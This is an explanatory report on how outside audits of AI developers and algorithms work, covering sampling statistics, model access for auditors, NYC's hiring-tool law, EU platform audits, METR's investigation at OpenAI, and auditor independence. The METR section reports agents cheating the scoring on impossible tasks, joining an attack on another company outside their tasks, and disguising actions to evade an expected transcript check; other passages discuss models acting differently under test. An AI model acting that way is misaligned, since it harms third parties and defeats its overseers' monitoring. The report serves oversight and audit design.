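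The auditor then tests whether the control operated throughout the year. For each change examined, the auditor checks that an approval exists, that the approver had the authority to give it, and that it came before the launch. The auditor should pick these changes from the log of what went live instead of the list of approvals, which would omit any change that nobody approved.

### What a sample can show

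Checking one change properly might take half an hour, so checking all 1,200 would take 600 hours. Auditors usually examine a sample instead. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to only some of the items in a group to evaluate a characteristic of the whole group. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from the UK audit regulator, notes that auditors commonly sample when testing controls because checking every use of a control would be impractical.

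Suppose the auditor picks 59 changes at random and finds that all of them had approval. If 5% of all changes lacked approval, the probability that a sample of 59 would contain none of them is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A clean sample would therefore be unlikely if the failure rate were 5% or higher, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of changes lacked approval. Lowering the limit to 1% requires a sample of 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 0.05. The required sample size is roughly three divided by the failure rate the auditor wants to rule out.

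A finding of "fewer than 5%" means the developer could still have made dozens of unapproved changes, since 5% of 1,200 is 60. An older version of the PCAOB standard told auditors to consider the failure rate they could tolerate, the rate they expected, and the acceptable risk of trusting a control too much. A regulator might reasonably tolerate far less than 5% for a safety filter.

If one of the 59 changes lacked approval, the auditor could say only that the failure rate was below about 8%. To allow for one failure and still support the 5% limit, the auditor would have needed to plan a sample of 93.

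There are only six model releases, so the auditor can check them all and, if the records are genuine, report that each had approval. That finding needs no statistics, but six approvals are weak evidence that the process is reliable. A process that fails one time in ten has a 53% chance of getting through six releases without a failure (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). At 95% confidence, six successes rule out only failure rates above about 39%.

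Random sampling is also poor at finding a single disastrous lapse. Suppose one of the 1,200 changes switched off the filter for questions about nerve agents without approval. A sample of 59 has a 4.9% chance of including that change, and a sample of 299 has a 25% chance. The auditor would have to check 1,140 changes to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The auditor can partly solve this problem by checking every high-risk change and sampling the rest, if the log shows which changes were high-risk. If the records are in a consistent format, a computer can also compare all 1,200 changes with the list of approvals. The auditor could then use the sample to judge whether the approvers looked at the test results.

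### Testing the model itself

An auditor has to test a filter to learn whether it works, because approval records can't show this. Researchers disagree about how much access to the model such tests require.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this lets an auditor find failures but not establish that there are none, because a model can receive too many different inputs to test them all. The paper calls for white-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal calculations. Auditors could use these to search for harmful inputs more efficiently. They could also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether dangerous abilities suppressed by safety training return.

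An auditor may want to know whether a model tells liberal and conservative users what each wants to hear. A black-box auditor can compare the model's answers to many users from both groups. A white-box auditor can also check whether a user's politics are detectable in the model's internal calculations. If they aren't, that is stronger evidence than similar answers alone that the model doesn't tailor its answers to users' politics.

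Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. This is the most useful kind of access for many compliance questions, because a model's weights contain no record of approvals.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. This access lets an auditor observe how the system behaves in practice and carries less risk for the company than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs more, so their position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues. But neither paper measured how much each extra degree of access improves an audit.

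### What access, data and computing power add

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this in three simulated audits. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the model's internals each probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, which was their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

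The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. An auditor might do this to check whether a hiring tool favours men. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes, and gave each probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries and larger probes reduced the error much more than deeper access did. That makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

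In the second task, the probe had to detect when a dishonest developer had replaced a model's answer with its answer to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small models that gave yes-or-no answers. Probes given only those answers did no better than guessing, regardless of their size or the number of queries. They did better when also given the raw score behind each answer, and better still with some of the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

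The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, using transcripts in which the models had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output helped a great deal, while layers farther from the output added little.

The table summarises the results. For the second and third tasks, the score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

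| Task | Deeper access | More queries or transcripts | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with moderately large probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped answers | Score starts at 0.50; raw score adds 0.08, last hidden layer 0.06, middle layer almost nothing, first layer 0.05 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
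| Lies | Layer closest to the output adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

An auditor could sometimes make up for limited access with other resources. In the fairness task, a large probe with 100 queries was quite accurate without any view inside the model. In the lie-detection task, extra transcripts helped but on average didn't fully replace access. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers scored 0.90, while probes with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92. With both 3,000 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, probes scored 0.98. For swapped answers, nothing could make up for seeing only the final yes or no.

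The results also varied between language models. Probes given only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, and Mistral was the only model for which more transcripts could replace access to hidden layers. A legal access requirement based on tests of one model could therefore be too weak or unnecessarily intrusive for another.

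Goyal and colleagues' probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, which is the most worrying result for auditors. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the Llama and Mistral probes scored 0.49 and 0.47. Extra transcripts usually made probes with hidden-layer access slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lie, possibly because the probes had learned the quirks of their training examples. An auditor with excellent access could easily trust such a detector too much.

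The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and the third used a benchmark instead of a real audit. None of them tested company records, although Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to documentation and logs. Still, the experiments suggest that a law should base an auditor's access on the claim being checked. An auditor checking for deception would usually do much better with access to the model's internals, though that access would add nothing to a check of the developer's approval rule.

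### What counts as "appropriate" access

The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to make the word more precise with three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Main extra information | Time |
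|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning | System prompt, safety measures, the company's statements about its own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, and the probabilities behind each word | Detailed methods behind the company's tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Also full access to internal calculations | Full internal test reports and transcripts, detailed contents of datasets | More than 20 working days |

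They match these levels to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They consider AL1 the minimum under the code and think companies could provide AL2 now. But they accept that others may read the code differently, so an auditor who adopted their scale would still have to defend that choice. The time limits alone would be a considerable change, since Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

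Charnock and colleagues also argue that one aspect of access, whether model access, information or time, doesn't appear to substitute for another. For example, an auditor with only black-box access would struggle to find a hidden backdoor even with the whole training dataset. This doesn't necessarily contradict Goyal and colleagues, who traded model access against queries and computing power. Charnock and colleagues concede that deeper access could partly make up for a short evaluation.

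### When someone has tampered with the evidence

A company that wants to mislead an auditor could write missing approvals after learning which changes the auditor sampled. It could also train a model to pass known tests, or give the auditor a safer version of the model than customers use. The swapped-answer experiment shows why asking more questions may not expose this kind of deception.

The auditor can make tampering harder by extracting records directly from the company's systems, instead of accepting files staff have prepared, and by securing a copy of the log before announcing the sample. For model tests, Brundage and colleagues recommend private questions and a testing environment that the company can't observe. They also suggest planting distinctive entries among the questions, which could later reveal whether the company had trained a model on them. At their higher assurance levels,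 the auditor also compares the audited model's statistical behaviour with that of the model in public use.

These precautions don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Auditors can look for signs of this, especially with access to the model's internal calculations, but the poor results on unfamiliar lies suggest they could miss it.

### From exceptions to a conclusion

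Suppose the auditor finds that one of the 59 sampled filter changes had no approval. The FRC says the UK sampling standard covers the nature and cause of such deviations as well as their number. A reviewer may have checked the change and forgotten to click "approve", or an engineer may have used the emergency bypass to meet a deadline.

If it was the bypass, the auditor should look at every use of it. If 11 of 14 uses had nothing to do with an emergency, that is a much more useful finding than an estimated failure rate of less than 8%. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors and explain what happened, and the auditor should keep the company's response on file. An auditor can also wrongly accuse a company of breaking a rule, for example because an approval was in a system nobody had mentioned.

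The auditor might conclude that the developer followed its approval rule except for 11 filter changes, and that the bypass needs a review procedure. The test in the Illinois law is whether the developer "substantially complied", and the answer would depend partly on what those changes did. Eleven spelling corrections would be minor, but switching off a weapons filter even once might not be.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, with disputes going to arbitration. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead reserves one of its four overall grades for "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The other three are for systems that fall short of baseline expectations, meet the baseline without evidence of best practice, or meet best practice. The separate grade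 keeps a lack of evidence from being mistaken for a pass or a fail.

To reach a grade, the assessor interviews people from managers to those the system affects, collects data, code and documents, and scores both the process and its results at each stage of the system's life. Kim and colleagues tried this method on a tool for labelling business documents and another for allocating public housing. They interviewed 11 people and consulted two experts. The interviews uncovered problems. One person described work on the labelling tool as "building something that no one was asking for", and staff turnover had left gaps in what each team knew about earlier decisions. But the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either project, so the trial tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the part of the method that depends on records.

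### How much confidence the conclusion deserves

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a whole company can support.

| Level | Length and access | The kind of conclusion it supports | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and a few internal documents | We found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
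| AAL-2 | Months; some access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
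| AAL-4 | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | The company obeyed its restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-1 would be too weak for checking the approval rule, because the auditor relies largely on the company's account of what happened. A developer with a well-written procedure that its staff ignored could receive a favourable report. An auditor would need at least the decision records and log samples available at AAL-2 to confirm that the approvals took place.

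In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

### The working papers

For the approval rule, the auditor's working papers would include the list of 1,200 changes, the method for choosing the 59, and the result of each check. They would also include the evidence on the 14 bypasses, the company's explanation, and the auditor's reasons for treating 11 of them as breaches.

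Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. If the auditor planned to accept no unapproved changes but later accepted 11, a reviewer could see that the standard had changed and ask why. The auditor can also protect the sample by recording the random seed used to choose it. A reviewer with the seed and the original list can draw the same 59 changes and confirm that nobody replaced any of them.

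## What have outside checks of algorithms and AI companies found so far?

No AI developer has yet gone through an audit like the one Illinois will require from 2028, but three related checks offer some evidence. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. The EU's largest online platforms have published yearly audits since late 2024. In August 2026, METR reported on how OpenAI's agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face.

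In New York, few employers published an audit, and nobody can tell how many were required to. The EU's auditors found many breaches but often gave no conclusion on matters the European Commission was already investigating. METR learned a lot in six days, but only about questions that OpenAI had agreed to.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion to hire an independent auditor each year to check the tool for race and gender bias. They must publish the auditor's report and tell applicants that they use the tool.

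The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 complies by publishing it.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how many employers published the required documents. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants.

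The other 253 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and face different requirements. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview 35% needs an audit, while one that reverses those weights doesn't.

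Only the employer knows how much weight it gives a tool's output, and the law doesn't require it to record why it considers itself exempt. The compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if all the employers behind the 253 missing reports used a covered tool, to 100%, if none did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them, and there was no way to check.

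A duty to keep a dated explanation of the exemption, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would give inspectors something to test.

The audits that employers published look surprisingly good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

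Employers have a reason to hide bad results, though this doesn't prove that they do. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost much more. The published reports also omitted 20% of the ratios because the groups involved each made up less than 2% of the data.

The audit criteria were also loose. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the city's rules let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers could exclude some periods of historical data if they disclosed this. Most employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't see the vendor's model or training data. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 published reports, covering 116 audits.

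### Why the city found so few violations

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants can't complain about software they don't know about, and an employer that ignores the law won't have told them.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It called enforcement of the city's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had received two complaints. Only three of the 12 test calls made by the comptroller's staff reached the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the comptroller's auditors found 17. These figures appear in *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology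 vendor's blog post.

Null compliance can't explain the whole gap between one and 17, because the second group of reviewers found problems that the first had missed. Better enforcement would have helped even without changing the law.

The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. The city has also passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The study could show whether the tools do harm, but it wouldn't narrow employers' discretion over which tools need an audit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the enforcement gaps in its August advice on AI hiring rules.

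### The EU's platform audits

Scope is much clearer under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission designates platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). The Commission's delegated regulation on audits calls for reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels.

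*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. The consultancy FTI audited X, formerly Twitter, and the AI specialist Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG has audited several of the platforms covered, including TikTok.

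| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Overall conclusion: negative | 84% | 83% |
| Overall conclusion: positive with comments | 5% | 4% |
| Overall conclusion: positive | 0% | 4% |
| No overall conclusion | 11% | 9% |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

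(In an earlier article, KPMG counted 18 of the first 19 overall conclusions as negative, apparently including the two platforms that the later study lists as having none.)

Most platforms met most of their obligations but failed overall, because a few breaches were enough for a negative overall conclusion. The improvement in the bottom three rows is harder to interpret, because the three shares add up to 100% in each round and so apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Those made up 20% of one platform's obligations in 2025.

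### Clear rules and vague ones

Auditors reached negative conclusions much more often on duties they could measure. For example, a platform must promptly tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors can check this with a sample of reports and their timestamps. In 2025, 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative.

Platforms must also take effective measures against "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children's wellbeing. Only 9% of the conclusions on that duty were negative, while 43% were positive with comments and 17% of platforms got no conclusion. The low share of negative conclusions doesn't show that platforms are better at protecting elections than at sending notifications, because nobody has defined how much protection is enough. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) notes that the delegated regulation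 lets companies set their own benchmarks. The public may therefore learn very little from reasonable assurance that a company met its own benchmark.

Albert found that the first auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing systemic risks. A platform must assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. In at least three audits, for example, the auditor recommended a clearer policy on when to do this. The auditors would have had to define "critical impact" to decide whether a particular launch had needed an assessment.

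Missing records caused other failures. Zalando, an online fashion shop, had one of the highest shares of obligations on which an auditor reached no conclusion, because its auditor lacked sufficient evidence. FTI couldn't verify that X had kept the documents supporting its risk assessment, as the DSA requires. X also told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but didn't produce that assessment.

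Auditors sometimes made little use of existing records. Platforms must publish statistics about the content they remove and send an explanation of each removal to a public EU database. Comparing the two could expose errors in either. According to Zornetta, auditors found material inaccuracies in the published information of nearly every platform, but few systematically compared the statistics with the database.

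### When auditors declined to conclude

The European Contact Group, an association of accounting firms, advises its members to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating the same obligation. It argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. For this reason, auditors in the first round gave no conclusion on the systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

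The association's argument has some merit, but an auditor always works from incomplete evidence and could state what evidence it examined. Withholding the conclusion leaves the public without an independent view of the obligations most in doubt.

X was also under investigation, but its first-round auditor, FTI, still concluded that it had failed to assess and reduce systemic risks properly. FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach a negative conclusion on those duties. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on them, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. The next section discusses how far a company's power to choose its auditor weakens an audit.

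Even members of the association handled investigations inconsistently. In 2025, X received a negative overall conclusion because of the number of investigations, although it received no negative conclusion on any single obligation. Facebook and Instagram received no overall conclusion, also because of the number of investigations.

### How the audits compare with the Commission's findings

The Commission had imposed €870 million in DSA fines by December 2026, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). X was fined €120 million and AliExpress €550 million, which leaves about €200 million for the shopping platform Temu.

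X's auditor, FTI, concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the law requires, although the Commission had accused X in preliminary findings of failing to do so. The Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaching transparency obligations, partly because its advertising archive lacked essential information.

KPMG reached no conclusion on AliExpress's handling of systemic risk in the first round of audits. Temu had published no audit report by December 2025, a year and a half after the Commission designated it.

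The Commission is slower than the auditors and covers fewer obligations. In January 2026, KPMG counted 58 requests for information and 15 investigations by the Commission, three of them finished. Two of those three ended with binding commitments and one with a fine. A negative audit conclusion carries no penalty by itself, so a company can wait to see whether the Commission acts.

FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). The rating came in the third round of reports, which platforms were still publishing in December 2026. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument, but only a regulator or a court can settle the dispute.

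These audits will soon cover ChatGPT. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026. Its auditor will have to judge whether OpenAI has done enough about the systemic risks of a chatbot, with even less precedent than the auditors of social networks had.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

A DSA auditor has a legal right to the data and premises it needs, whereas METR had only what OpenAI agreed to provide. On 29 July 2026, METR and OpenAI settled on seven questions: which models took part in the attack, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test the agents were taking had contributed. OpenAI added the last question and set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July.

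Three researchers did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but returned twice, for six days in total. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied computing credits that METR valued at about $400,000.

| Subject | What the researchers had | What they did not have |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity | About 1,300 transcripts, including written reasoning | Exact times for most actions; parts lost when systems reset |
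| Agents' messages | More than 70,000 messages and files | Some messages sent by other routes |
| Earlier events | One transcript from before 6 July | Messages erased when OpenAI replaced the affected system |
| The models | GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model | The unreleased model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had shut down |
| Company systems | Datasets on request; talks with nine OpenAI researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
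| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms | The final say over non-public information, which OpenAI could redact |

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that exchanged messages but did nothing resembling an attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a search for any agent that had used the main message board.

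METR then tested whether this set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

### What METR could and could not establish

METR gave preliminary answers to all seven questions. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the unreleased research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat the scoring. They joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also tried to disguise their actions because they expected an automated check of their transcripts, which OpenAI had not set up.

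The researchers had six days to analyze more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. The model made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one chart, and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. METR saw no specific case of it lying but couldn't rule that out.

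OpenAI redacted details such as how it had trained and used the research model. METR could quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning and had to paraphrase others. It reported that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR stood by its findings, but said it had worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions.

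The larger gaps came from the scope. The researchers didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the planned fixes would work. They also had no legal standard for judging OpenAI's conduct, so this was a third-party assessment of what happened, not a compliance audit. METR has said a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

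Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. The law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents were taking a test when they broke into another company's systems. Better records would not have made the attack reportable, because the definition excluded it.

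### Whether staff can speak to assessors

Talking with OpenAI's researchers helped METR understand how the company had put the datasets together. An assessor who has only the files may not know what is missing from them, so it matters whether staff feel free to answer questions.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns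 or speaking out".

The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor have a reason to say less.

Whistleblower laws may not help much, because they mainly protect people who report wrongdoing, and an engineer who explains to an assessor how a colleague chose the transcripts isn't reporting any. The company and the assessor could agree in writing, before the work starts, which staff the assessor may question and what those staff may disclose. A law that requires audits could also require such an agreement and forbid retaliation against anyone who follows it.

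## What keeps an auditor honest when the audited company pays?

In most audit markets, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who reports a serious breach may lose the client, and one with a reputation for leniency may attract new clients. Even without a bribe, these incentives can lead an auditor to settle for a smaller sample or accept a weak explanation for a missing approval.

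Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but a developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire someone else next year. X switched auditors after FTI's negative audit of its platform, though it may have had other reasons. One case can't show how much letting companies choose their auditors distorts audits. A field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence.

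### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly audit. The auditor visits in three seasons to measure pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases. The original rules had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

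These safeguards failed. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). At the lower price, auditors probably made up some of the readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

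1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. They paid auditors 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks. These were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

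Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The figures for particles from boiler chimneys show the difference:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

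Auditors in the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the table shows that some auditors still misreported their results.

Some firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants in the reformed one. The difference therefore can't be explained only by more honest auditors volunteering for the reformed system. The same firm reported more or less honestly depending on who had hired it and whether anyone would check.

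About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

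The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings up to 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a serious penalty.

Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the reformed group. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work, and would still gain from a reputation for leniency if checks were the only reform. The trial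 also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the back-checks could eventually collude with auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the choice. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*, the scheme also included fixed fees and rechecks. India's national rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause in the rules still refers to audits assigned by the "project proponent", which is the company, and this appears to conflict with random assignment.

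### Financial audits after Enron

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States put financial auditors under supervision but let companies keep choosing and paying them. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At listed companies, a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are being audited, now hires the auditor. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the lead partner must change every five years. Three former SEC chairs also wanted to require companies to change audit firms, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

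The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audits. Inspectors rely on the auditor's working papers, which firms must keep for seven years. The papers must be detailed enough that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could follow the work. After a deadline, the firm can't delete anything from the file, and it must date and explain any additions. An inspector of AI audits in Illinois might have much less evidence to review, because developers there can forbid auditors to copy it.

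PCAOB inspectors select some of each firm's audits and count those in which the auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) notes that such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors also tend to choose riskier audits, so the rates don't describe the average audit. These are the combined rates for the Big Four accounting firms, from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*:

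| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient audits | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Two decades after Enron, inspectors still found inadequate evidence in a quarter of the Big Four audits they selected. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. The rate for audits of brokerage firms was 66%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

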